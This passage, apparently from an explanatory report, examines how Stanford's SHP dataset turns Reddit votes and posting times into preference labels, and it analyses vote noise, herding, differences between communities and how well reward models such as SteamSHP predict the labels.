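time(A)  ≥ time(B)  ≥ time(C)
```

so A and C also meet both conditions, and SHP includes "A preferred to C" as well. If the scores of five answers rise with time, anyone who knows the four labels between neighbouring answers can work out the other six.

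The labels within a post also cannot form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's score would then have to be higher than itself.

If a researcher labels each pair of answers by a separate majority vote, the labels can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model can put all three pairs in the order the majority prefers.

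SHP's labels cannot contradict each other within a thread, because each label comes from comparing two scores. This consistency is not evidence that the voters agreed. If the scores themselves are used as rewards, they fit every label in the thread. When a model fails to predict the labels, the difficulty is therefore in working out the order of the scores from the text, not in contradictions within a thread. Labels from different threads can still conflict, since the same joke can win in one thread and lose in another.

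### Other ways of turning votes into labels

Researchers had made preference pairs from votes before SHP, but they handled posting time differently. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) describes the unpublished Anthropic data that Stanford cites as a precedent. For each Reddit post, the researchers drew two comments from the same point in the discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes as better, regardless of when each was posted. This produced 1.1 million training pairs.

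They collected another 5.8 million pairs from StackExchange, where they first converted upvotes to a coarser scale:

```
score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number
        + 1 if the asker accepted the answer
```

An answer with a negative vote count got −1. On this scale, answers with 12 and 18 upvotes both get 4, so they cannot form a pair, while an answer with 25 upvotes gets 5. The rounding removes many small differences in votes but does not correct for the advantage of early answers. But each post or question supplied just one pair, so the pairs don't overlap as SHP's do.

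The bias may have mattered less for Anthropic's purpose. Askell and colleagues used the votes only for a preference model's first round of training, before fine-tuning it on smaller datasets for other tasks. They found that this first round helped the model learn those tasks from fewer examples. It helped more when they replaced each ranking with two separate judgements, one that the winner was good and one that the loser was bad. With 500 pairs for fine-tuning, this change raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average. They think this is because a model may have to unlearn a detailed ranking when it moves to a new task. It would also have to unlearn the errors caused by posting time.

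Gao and colleagues controlled for time by pairing replies posted within an hour of each other, rather than by using the order in which they were posted. Both replies had to respond to the same comment or post. The winner's score had to exceed the loser's by a minimum amount, and a reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the loser. They built 40.7 million pairs from votes and tens of millions more from the number of replies each comment received.

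A one-hour window allows the earlier reply to be the preferred one, so an answer that is both first and best can enter the data if another follows within the hour. But the window excludes slow discussions, and it only reduces the difference in exposure, because an hour can be most of the time that a comment in a busy thread gets attention. Gao and colleagues accept that some differences in visibility may remain. They had five judges compare each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies to see how votes relate to people's preferences under controlled conditions.

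*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) later applied SHP's rule to r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people write short stories in response to a prompt. The preferred story must have more upvotes and a later posting time. *LitBench* is otherwise stricter than SHP, requiring at least 10 upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25% of the preferred story's total. The dataset has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. In October 2026, *EnGRICH*, a study of how written criticism from people can improve AI judges, used the test pairs as one of its seven benchmarks.

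Applied to the four answers from the earlier example, the methods give quite different results:

| Method | Condition on time | Condition on votes | Pairs from the four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues, Reddit data | none stated | winner has more | one of the six, drawn at random |
| Gao and colleagues | at most one hour apart | minimum gap | none |
| SHP | winner not earlier | both scores at least 2 | two |
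| Fein and colleagues | winner later | both at least 10, gap of at least 25% | the same two |

Under the first method, the hour-1 answer wins any pair it is in. Under the other three, it never appears.

Fein and colleagues also found that the preferred story was the longer one in 65% of their pairs. Readers may like longer stories, but a longer story also takes more time to write, so it tends to appear later, and the timestamp rule allows only the later story to win. The votes alone can't separate these explanations. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced, which was not done for SHP.

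LitBench also tested whether the filters help by training the same one-billion-parameter reward model on differently filtered data and measuring its accuracy on LitBench's test pairs. With 395,000 pairs chosen by votes but not by time, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs selected with the timestamp rule but without most of the other filters, it reached 70%, though the model strongly favoured longer stories. The much smaller LitBench training set, with every filter applied, gave better results than either.

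This is some evidence for the timestamp rule, but the comparison favours models trained on pairs that follow the rule, because the test pairs follow it too. The two larger training sets also differ in more than timing, since only the first excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes.

A check that doesn't depend on Reddit's votes is more informative. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts and ranked the stories with an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on LitBench. They then showed 46 crowdworkers the best- and worst-ranked story for each prompt, and the workers generally preferred the best-ranked one. A model trained on labels made from votes and posting times can therefore learn something that people outside Reddit recognise as quality. The study did not include a model trained without the timestamp rule, so it can't show how much of the result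 is due to that rule and how much to the stricter vote thresholds and the balancing of length.

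## Why the labels are noisy and differ between communities

An SHP label can be hard to predict because the vote was close and partly a matter of luck, or because the community that voted likes something other communities dislike. More votes would reduce the effect of luck, but they would not make cooks and historians agree on what a good answer looks like. When researchers pool all 18 communities, both problems appear as a mismatch between the model's choice and the label.

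### Chance in small vote counts

SHP accepts comments with a score of 2, which can mean a single upvote. To see how little such a score settles, suppose that nobody downvotes and that each answer's upvotes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for a count of events when many people each have a small chance of causing one. If an answer can expect λ upvotes, the chance that it gets exactly k is

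```
P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!
```

Say answer A can expect 2 upvotes and answer B can expect 1, so readers like A twice as much, and a label favouring A is right. If the same thread ran again with new readers voting independently, A would come out ahead about 61% of the time. The two would tie 21% of the time, and B would win 18% of the time. The same sum for other expected counts gives (rounded):

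| Expected upvotes, A and B | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 and 1 | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| 3 and 1 | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| 5 and 4 | 57% | 13% | 31% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The top and bottom rows have the same ratio of upvotes, but repeating the vote reverses the label in 18% of cases in one and under 1% in the other. A filter on score ratio can therefore keep an unreliable label and drop a reliable one. With a cutoff of 2, scores of 4 and 2 (3 upvotes against 1) pass, while scores of 41 and 21 narrowly fail.

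SHP has no ties, and each comment needs at least one upvote. If we apply those two conditions to a pair of answers that would get 2 and 1 upvotes on average, a quarter of the resulting labels favour the answer that readers like less, so even someone who knew exactly what readers think could predict at most about 75% of the labels. Two separate rounds of voting on the same pair would produce the same label only about 62% of the time.

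Pairs like this are easy to find. In the askacademia thread about overlong student presentations, nine of the 13 labels rest on a difference of one or two votes. By contrast, the raspberry pair's gap of 174 votes is nearly eight times the standard deviation that the Poisson model predicts, so sampling luck can't plausibly explain it.

The model is probably too kind to SHP, because it assumes that each reader votes without regard to the others.

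### Herding

Reddit readers can usually see how others have voted. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Reddit shows the top 200 comments in a discussion, in the ranking the reader has chosen. If readers tend to follow the votes they see, an early upvote affects later votes.

It is hard to tell from ordinary voting data whether existing votes influence later ones, because a comment with a high score may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, avoided this problem by assigning false votes at random. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news-discussion site that they could not name for legal reasons and that MIT News describes as similar to Reddit. According to the encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*, 4,049 comments received a false upvote and 1,942 a false downvote, in proportion to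 the site's normal mix of votes. The other 95,290 served as a control group.

The next person to see a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than in the control group. These comments also ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to finish with a very high rating.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that false downvotes, by contrast, led some readers to add downvotes and others to correct them with upvotes, and that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. He also considers whether false votes merely attracted a different sort of voter, but the researchers found little sign of that. False votes did draw attention and more voting, but the share of upvotes also changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

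To see what this could do to a label, take two equally good answers that can each expect 20 upvotes, and let a lucky early vote raise one of them by a quarter, to 25. Under the Poisson model, the lucky answer then wins about 75% of the time. In a thread ten times as busy, with 250 expected upvotes against 200, it wins 99% of the time. Extra votes wash out sampling luck, but here they make an accidental advantage look like a firm preference. (The calculation assumes that a genuine early upvote has the same effect as a false one, and that Reddit's readers behave like those on the other site.)

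SHP's timestamp rule reduces the effect of herding towards earlier comments, because the preferred comment must have scored higher despite being posted later. The rule doesn't correct for herding that follows a lucky first vote on the later comment.

Herding may also be stronger in some communities than in others. MIT News reports that it appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". This suggests that changemyview might be more prone to herding than askengineers, though the categories match SHP's subreddits only loosely. The researchers didn't know why topics differed.

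Stanford acknowledges in SHP's documentation that a Reddit score isn't necessarily what you would get by asking people to judge each comment independently and adding up their answers. It is also unclear whether seeing a score changes someone's preference permanently or only for the moment. A model trained on SHP might therefore predict Reddit scores well but do worse at predicting the preferences of people who never see a score, or who discuss the answers before voting.

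### Facts, and who is voting

Votes would not measure accuracy even if they were free of luck and herding. Stanford warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite nothing to support their claims. It names askhistorians as an exception, since its strict moderators expect citations, but that community supplies under 1% of SHP's pairs.

Most voters on a question about a sick cat or an employment contract are presumably not vets or lawyers. They are better able to judge whether an answer is clear, confident and kind than whether it is true, so nearly all of them will upvote a mistake that sounds right. Such errors are consistent rather than random, so a model can learn them and achieve high test accuracy.

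The voters aren't a cross-section of the public either. Stanford, citing the Pew Research Center, says that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries. It has no figures for individual subreddits, so nobody can tell from SHP how voters in askbaking differ from those in askphysics. More votes from the same population would make the score a more precise measure of that population's taste, but not a better measure of anyone else's.

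### Comparison with paid annotators

Labels from paid annotators are noisy too. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers sounds close to a coin toss, but it combines the disagreement of two people. If each of them independently picks the more popular reply with probability q, they agree with probability

```
q² + (1 − q)²
```

This equals 0.63 when q is about 0.75. Under that simple assumption, a single HH-RLHF label would match a large crowd's choice about 75% of the time.

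There is no equivalent figure for SHP. Each thread ran only once, with one set of voters. SHP records only net totals, not individual votes, so researchers can't estimate how repeatable the scores are by splitting the voters at random into two halves and comparing the results. Many voters also never compared the two answers in a pair, since a reader can upvote one without having read the other.

The 62% from the Poisson example is close to Anthropic's 63% only by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen. It applies to pairs with one or two expected upvotes, and for pairs like the raspberry one the model gives a repeatability near 100%. Asking annotators to relabel a sample of SHP would measure how well votes match the judgement of outsiders, which is worth knowing but wouldn't show how repeatable the votes are.

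So a claim that SHP is noisier or cleaner than HH-RLHF has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how well models predict each set of labels, rather than on agreement rates.

### What Reddit voters reward

Some of that evidence comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, who looked for the features that separate preferred from rejected answers in seven datasets. They call their Reddit data Stanford Human Preferences, but according to their appendix it is a filtered part of SHP-2. They kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other, took at most 1,000 pairs from each subreddit, and removed questions with objectively correct answers. The results therefore describe clear votes, mostly on advice and opinion, from a wider range of communities than the original 18.

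Their method identifies what voters like without anyone having to guess in advance. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then re-expresses each difference using about four features from a list of 32. A language model describes each feature in words, based on pairs in which the feature is strong, and another checks the description on 300 further pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

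Some of the features they found in the Reddit data:

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
| anecdote or encouragement in place of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| joke or one-liner in place of guidance | +3 | 11% |
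| no follow-up question to the asker | −9 | 11% |
| brief reply without substance | −12 | 8% |

Only 12 of the 25 Reddit features with reliable descriptions were statistically significant predictors of the votes, so an effect as small as the one for jokes needs more support. The descriptions are also rough. Both "concise" and "long" answers appear near the top, while a feature for detailed replies of several sentences has an effect of −10. Movva and colleagues point out that a short phrase can't capture everything that makes a feature active.

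A second analysis, better suited to comparing datasets, used a language model to judge 10,000 pairs from each dataset against the same list of features. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit voters also liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, disliked such answers. Reddit voters generally leaned the same way as users of LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, and the opposite way from annotators in the three datasets that recruited them.

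Reddit users and paid annotators may respond differently to humour partly because they judged different jokes. People wrote the Reddit jokes for an audience they knew, while language models from 2022 or earlier wrote the ones in HH-RLHF. A crowdworker who rejected a model's feeble joke might have upvoted a good one. Movva and colleagues describe their features as correlates of people's choices, not causes.

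They also trained a reward model on each dataset and scored each model by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results do not entirely fit the reputation of Reddit votes.

| Dataset | AUC of the trained reward model |
|---|---:|
| Reddit (filtered SHP-2) | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 |
| PRISM | 0.722 |
| LMArena | 0.716 |

PRISM is another collection of conversations about values and contentious subjects. The filtered Reddit labels were the most predictable of the five. One likely reason is that the filter removes the pairs that account for most of the noise in the Poisson example. Another is that two people on a forum often write very different answers, whereas two samples from a chatbot can be nearly the same. Some of the predictability may also come from side effects of the timestamp rule, such as differences between quick and slow replies. Even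 so, the result is evidence against votes being an inherently poor signal. Much of the noise in SHP probably comes from pairs with few votes or narrow margins.

### Votes in askacademia

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, took the opposite approach and began with a fixed list of factors. Their data is also from SHP-2, but from a single community, askacademia, which is in the original SHP as well. For each pair they determined which answer had more of a given factor, mostly with GPT-4o's help, and compared that with the vote:

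```
factor score = (agreements − disagreements) / all pairs counted
```

A score of 1 means voters always chose the answer with more of the factor, and 0 means the factor made no difference. When Oh and colleagues study judgements of existing answers, they leave out pairs that tie on the factor. The share of pairs in which voters chose the answer with more of the factor is then (1 + score) / 2.

| Factor | Score | Voters chose the answer with more |
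|---|---:|---:|
| answers the core question | 0.248 | 62% |
| share of facts that add helpful information | 0.193 | 60% |
| number of facts | 0.162 | 58% |
| length | 0.151 | 58% |
| coherence | 0.113 | 56% |
| share of facts that may be wrong or misleading | 0.089 | 54% |
| fluency | 0.088 | 54% |
| share of facts off the main subject | 0.002 | 50% |
| share of facts that don't match the post | −0.074 | 46% |

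Voters reward helpfulness, but none of these factors comes close to determining the vote. For comparison, the top factor in OpenAI's summarization data, whether a summary has the same intent as the post, scores 0.596. Hired labellers with detailed instructions seem to apply a few criteria fairly consistently, while askacademia's voters do not, at least not these criteria.

The positive score for misinformation is the closest thing here to a measurement of how votes relate to truth. But under its instructions, GPT-4o counted any assumption about the user, and any medical, legal or financial advice, as potentially misleading. On a forum where people ask for career advice, that definition will catch many good answers. Oh and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts and found that 70% were right for individual facts and 87% for whole answers. Most of the mistakes were false alarms about exaggerated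 phrases. The score doesn't show that academics prefer falsehoods, but it gives no sign that voters punish doubtful claims, which fits Stanford's warning.

The variation in votes that the listed factors don't explain could be noise, or it could come from qualities missing from the list. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It covers 42 prediction tasks from seven fields, including votes on Reddit stories and jokes and on StackExchange answers, though not SHP itself. Each task compared a model trained directly on the texts with one given only scores on written criteria. The model trained on the texts did better in every field, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging. Community votes were the hardest to put into words of the kinds of shared judgement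 studied. A rubric's failure to explain Reddit votes is therefore weak evidence that the votes are random.

### Differences among other Reddit communities

Neither Movva and colleagues' pooled sample nor a study of askacademia alone can show how communities differ. The most detailed comparison, *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), uses other Reddit data, taken from the Pushshift archive. It sampled up to 100,000 preference pairs from each of 680 communities and tested its method on 45 of them, chosen at random.

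PrefPalette is designed to predict votes from 19 named attributes. Nine concern style and manners, such as formality, humour and empathy, and ten are broad human values, such as tradition and achievement. A large language model rewrote comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the rest the same, and small models learned to recognise each attribute from these rewrites. The preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in a given context.

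The table gives the share of votes that GPT-4o, the ordinary reward model and PrefPalette each predicted correctly. Only GPT-4o was not trained on the communities' votes.

| Community | GPT-4o | Ordinary reward model | PrefPalette |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| confession | 59.1% | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| AskHistorians | 66.8% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| explainlikeimfive | 62.4% | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| unpopularopinion | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.2% |
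| NoStupidQuestions | 61.3% | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Average of 45 | 57.9% | 80.9% | 84.9% |

Predictability differs by more than 20 points between the communities in the top and bottom rows. AskHistorians and explainlikeimfive are also in SHP, but these figures don't apply to SHP because Li and colleagues selected and labelled their pairs differently. GPT-4o's results suggest that a general idea of a good comment predicts preferences only slightly better than guessing, and that most of what the trained models learned is specific to Reddit or to one community.

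Votes depend on more than taste. Giving the ordinary reward model information about time raised its average accuracy from 80.9% to 83.7%, a larger gain than the 19 attributes then brought. In this data, some of the predictable part of a vote probably reflects when people posted. When Li and colleagues trained on comments from 2022 and tested on comments from January 2023, accuracy fell to 69.3% for PrefPalette and 56.2% for the ordinary reward model. Either tastes change quickly or the models had learned a lot about passing topics. SHP draws on each subreddit's most popular posts of all time, so a single domain may also mix several periods.

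The weights that PrefPalette learned match what a Reddit user might expect. Verbosity mattered most in AskHistorians and least in NoStupidQuestions. Sarcasm mattered most in MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories of following bad orders to the letter, and supportiveness mattered most in a forum for people with narcissistic parents. But a weight shows only how much the model used an attribute, not how strongly voters care about it. Li and colleagues also measured the correlation between verbosity and votes directly, and found 0.12 in AskHistorians and −0.06 in HighQualityGifs. These correlations differ in sign, as the weights would suggest, but both are small.

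### How pooling turns a difference into noise

Suppose two communities vote on pairs of answers, where one answer is a joke and the other is a plain explanation. The joke wins 80% of the time in community X and 20% in community Y. Anyone who knows which community voted can predict 80% of the labels in either one.

Now mix equal numbers of pairs from both and remove the names. The joke wins half the time:

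```
0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5
```

A model given only the two answers can do no better than guess. In the Bradley-Terry model, the joke's reward should be 1.39 above the explanation's in X and 1.39 below it in Y, so a single reward scale for both communities has to give the two answers equal rewards. The answers provide about 0.28 bits of usable information about each label when the community is known and none when it isn't. The pooled labels look like pure noise even though nobody's tastes have changed, and collecting more votes per comment would not help.

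The outcome is in some ways worse when the communities are unequal in size. If X supplies 90% of the pairs, the joke wins 74% of the time overall, and the model learns that jokes are good. It is then right on 80% of X's pairs and only 20% of Y's, but its overall accuracy is still 74%, so the failure on Y is easy to miss. SHP's communities are also very unequal in size.

The problem is usually milder than in this example, because a preference model normally sees the question as well. A question about sourdough suggests that bakers are voting, and a large enough model can learn to value different things in different contexts. It is less clear how much models do this. When Movva and colleagues predicted Reddit votes from embeddings with a simple linear model, including the question did not help, as the AUC was 0.770 without it and 0.762 with it. Their fine-tuned reward model reached 0.833 on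 the same data, but it differed from the linear model in too many ways to attribute the improvement to context. Some questions could also be asked in several subreddits. A person asking why the sky is blue might get a physicist's answer in askphysics and a friendlier one in explainlikeimfive, and a model would need the subreddit's name to determine which to prefer.

Giving a model the community's name is the direct way to separate real differences between communities from error. If the model's accuracy rises, the gain measures disagreement that had looked like noise. Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed, a set of community preferences from Reddit that is separate from SHP, for this kind of work. They also developed ComPO, a training method that Li and colleagues describe as a version of DPO in which the probability of an answer also depends on the user's community. SHP's `domain` field makes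 it possible to compare accuracy with and without the community's name on its 18 subreddits.

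## How well models predict the votes, within and across communities

SHP's creators trained two models to predict the votes and released them as SteamSHP. Both are versions of FLAN-T5, a family of open text-to-text models from Google. SteamSHP-XL has 3 billion parameters and SteamSHP-Large has 780 million. Their accuracy is a useful reference for how predictable SHP is, although it depends a good deal on the pairs used for training and testing.

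### How SteamSHP works

SteamSHP takes the post and both comments as a single text, ending with a question about which response is better, and outputs one letter, A or B. In an example from Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the smaller model's documentation, the poster's grocery service delivered 50 pounds of limes instead of 5. The model picks comment B, which says only "Lime marmalade lol", over comment A, which suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities.

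Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer separately. To get one from SteamSHP, researchers put the answer in position A and a single full stop in position B, then use the probability the model assigns to A as the score. The advice about freezing juice scores 0.86 this way. Nearly every answer scores between 0.8 and 1 because almost any answer is better than a full stop, so a score means little without another to compare it with. Scoring two comments separately and picking the one with the higher score reduces accuracy by only half a percentage point compared with showing the model both at once. One score per answer therefore captures nearly all the information the model uses to compare a pair, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Afzali and colleagues later used the smaller SteamSHP model to evaluate aligned models.

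The makers had 392,000 training pairs, SHP's 348,718 and about 43,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, but they used only 125,000. Training did not converge on inputs over 512 tokens, so they shortened the post where necessary and dropped the pair if it was still too long. They also got better results from fewer, clearer pairs than from the full set, so they took only SHP pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and no more than five from any one post. They did not filter HH-RLHF this way, so its share of the training data may have risen from a ninth to as much as a third.

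SteamSHP-XL predicts 72.8% of the test labels correctly and SteamSHP-Large predicts 72.0%, a difference of less than one point even though XL has nearly four times as many parameters. The SteamSHP-Large test includes HH-RLHF pairs and omits 2,132 of the 20,753 available pairs, about a tenth, because they were too long. The developers shortened posts but not comments, so the missing pairs are mostly ones with long comments. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would judge the long, sourced answers that askhistorians expects.

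Stanford reports that a single FLAN-T5-XL model trained on all the subreddits has an accuracy of 65% to 80% on individual ones. SteamSHP-Large has a similar spread. The margins of error below are minimums, calculated as if the pairs were independent and none had been left out.

| Test data | SteamSHP-Large accuracy | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| asksocialscience | 82.3% | ±5.5 |
| legaladvice | 79.6% | ±2.5 |
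| askanthropology | 79.3% | ±4.9 |
| askphysics | 78.9% | ±3.3 |
| askvet | 77.0% | ±5.5 |
| askhr | 75.1% | ±4.3 |
| askhistorians | 74.8% | ±6.6 |
| askacademia | 74.4% | ±2.1 |
| explainlikeimfive | 73.1% | ±2.7 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 73.1% | ±1.8 |
| askcarguys | 73.0% | ±8.0 |
| asksciencefiction | 72.7% | ±2.0 |
| askculinary | 72.0% | ±1.7 |
| askengineers | 71.5% | ±1.7 |
| changemyview | 69.8% | ±2.1 |
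| askscience | 69.3% | ±2.9 |
| askdocs | 69.2% | ±4.2 |
| askphilosophy | 68.4% | ±3.5 |
| askbaking | 66.6% | ±2.4 |

The unweighted average of these rows is 73.7%. The published 72.0% is apparently the accuracy over all pairs pooled, which gives the large communities more weight, and the four largest all score 72% or less. More training data evidently did not make a community easier to predict. askbaking has the third-largest training file and the lowest accuracy, while asksocialscience has the smallest file and the highest accuracy.

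The differences between communities also show up with another model. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained reward models based on Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on one subreddit at a time. These predicted 77% of the labels in legaladvice, 74% in explainlikeimfive and 67% in askscience. The order was the same for SteamSHP-Large, which was trained on all 18 communities together and predicted 80%, 73% and 69%. This suggests that the differences come more from the votes and the answers than from the model, and that training on all the communities together did little harm in these three, perhaps because the questions usually reveal which forum they come from.

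### Why accuracy rises with the score ratio

A model's accuracy depends on how close the votes were, even if its judgement of the answers stays the same. Suppose a model recognises the answer that readers really like better with probability q, and the vote favours that same answer with probability c. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the voters' luck, its prediction matches the label with probability

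```
q · c + (1 − q) · (1 − c)
```

Suppose q is 0.8. If two answers have expected upvote counts of 2 and 1, about a quarter of the labels are wrong, so c is 0.75 and the model's measured accuracy is 65%. If the expected counts are 40 and 20, the label is almost always right and the measured accuracy is 80%.

In practice q also rises, because an answer that wins by a wide margin is usually better in some way that a model can detect. Stanford therefore recommends reporting a curve of accuracy against score ratio instead of a single figure, which mixes close votes with clear ones. If one team tests a model on all of SHP and another tests the same model only on pairs with a ratio of 2 or more, the second will report higher accuracy. Reporting accuracy by vote difference would also help, because the same ratio can come from few votes or many.

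Stanford's own example of such a curve comes from FLAN-T5-XL models trained on askculinary. One trained only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2, and on at most five pairs per post. It was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5 than a model trained without those restrictions, and Stanford saw no real disadvantage at higher ratios. The gain on test pairs with ratios under 2 is surprising, because the restricted model never trained on such pairs. It apparently learned more about what cooks like from the clear votes than the other model learned from clear and close votes together, though some of the gain may come from the limit per post.

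### Usable information

Accuracy counts a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Usable information, the measure of difficulty used in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, takes confidence into account. SHP's makers ask users of the dataset to cite that paper.

The paper motivates the measure with encryption. If somebody encrypted every comment in SHP, the text would still contain exactly as much information about the votes in the classical sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary language model, however, could no longer predict anything. Difficulty therefore has to be defined relative to a family of models V, such as all the models that fine-tuning FLAN-T5-Large could produce:

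```
H_V(Y)     = lowest average of −log2 f[∅](Y)  over models f in V
H_V(Y|X)   = lowest average of −log2 f[X](Y)  over models f in V
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)
```

X is the input, Y is the label, ∅ is an empty input, and f[X](Y) is the probability that model f assigns to the correct label given X. The first line measures the uncertainty of the best model in the family when the input is empty, and the second measures it when the input is the post and comments. The difference, I_V, is the usable information in bits. To estimate it, a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on the real inputs and another on blank ones, then averages the two quantities over pairs that neither copy was trained on.

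The pointwise version, PVI, applies the same idea to a single pair:

```
PVI(x → y) = log2 g'[x](y) − log2 g[∅](y)
```

Here g' is the model that trained on real inputs and g is the one that trained on blanks. Averaging PVI over a test set gives the usable information. In SHP the answers are in random order, so a model that sees nothing can only give each label a probability of 0.5. If the full model gives the correct label 0.8, the PVI is log2(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If it gives the correct label only 0.2, the PVI is log2(0.2/0.5), or −1.32 bits, so a confident mistake costs more than a confident success earns. A model that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time averages

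```
0.8 · 0.68 − 0.2 · 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits
```

which is the figure for the community that prefers a joke 80% of the time. The most that a balanced two-way label can provide is 1 bit. By the same arithmetic, a model that predicts 72% of labels and whose confidence is well calibrated, so that its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, extracts at least 0.14 bits. That is a small part of the total, but nobody knows how much of the rest is luck in the voting that no model could predict.

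Usable information is also a more sensitive sign of overfitting than accuracy. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta trained four models for ten passes over SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. By the end, usable information had dropped to its lowest point, while accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models lost confidence in correct labels well before they began to choose wrong ones. SHP's repeated comments make overfitting easy, so Stanford suggests training for only a few passes. SHP users would also have good reason to track usable information.

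PVI can also help find bad labels. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, some of the examples with the lowest PVI were mislabelled. In SHP, the pairs with the lowest values would probably include some decided by luck or herding and others that reflect a community's unusual tastes. Somebody would have to read the pairs to tell these apart.

Training one model on all of SHP and averaging its PVI over the askbaking pairs shows how hard askbaking's votes are to predict for a model trained on every community. The paper warns that this average isn't the usable information of the askbaking subset, because the model was optimised for the whole pool. To find out how hard the votes are in themselves, a researcher would have to train a model on askbaking alone. SteamSHP's accuracies in the table above have the same limitation.

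The paper presents a way to measure a dataset's difficulty, but does not apply it to SHP. It appeared at a conference in July 2022, before SHP's release, and develops the method on SNLI, a similar dataset called MultiNLI, CoLA, and a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. Stanford says it created SHP using the paper's techniques, but does not explain at which step. Researchers now routinely cite the paper as the source of SHP.

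### Reddit votes and chat preferences

SteamSHP-Large predicts Reddit votes about as accurately as it predicts the choices of paid workers who compare two chat replies, even though votes seem a messier signal. Its results are the closest comparison of one model on both kinds of label. It scores 73.1% on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs, which is about one point from its accuracy on SHP as a whole and within the margin of error. Its accuracy is above 73.1% in nine SHP communities and below it in the other nine.

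Google's results favour SHP more clearly. Sidahmed and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes from PaLM 2, a Google language model of 2023, separately on each of three datasets:

| Size of PaLM 2 | SHP | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XXS | 80.2% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| XS | 82.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| S | 83.2% | 76.6% | 78.7% |

SHP was the most predictable of the three datasets at every size, by about 4 to 5 points over TL;DR and 5 to 7 over HH-RLHF. But the HH-RLHF labels used here are for harm, and judging which reply is less harmful is a different task from judging which is more helpful. Movva and colleagues also found a higher AUC for filtered Reddit votes than for HH-RLHF, though their filter removed the close votes.

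Chat preferences are also hard for small models to predict. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes to label HH-RLHF pairs. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, matched 63.2% of the human labels on helpfulness and 63.5% on harmlessness. A model 14 times as large reached only 67.2% and 67.1%. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, found a similar limit when they tried to predict which of two conversations a person would pick in another set of chats. Their predictors used length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Accuracy reached about 66%, and tuning the predictors changed it by at most half a percentage point.

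SteamSHP-Large gets 73% on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs, ten points more than Afzali and colleagues' half-billion-parameter Qwen model gets on HH-RLHF, though the Qwen model is not much smaller. The two teams used different amounts of training data and different test pairs, and SteamSHP reads both answers together while the Qwen models score them one at a time. Differences in method can thus change accuracy by more than any gap between SHP and HH-RLHF in the comparisons above, so SteamSHP's 72% on SHP and the Qwen model's 63% on HH-RLHF don't show that Reddit votes are much easier to predict. SteamSHP and the best PaLM 2 model also differ by ten points on SHP, and part of that gap may come from which pairs each team kept.

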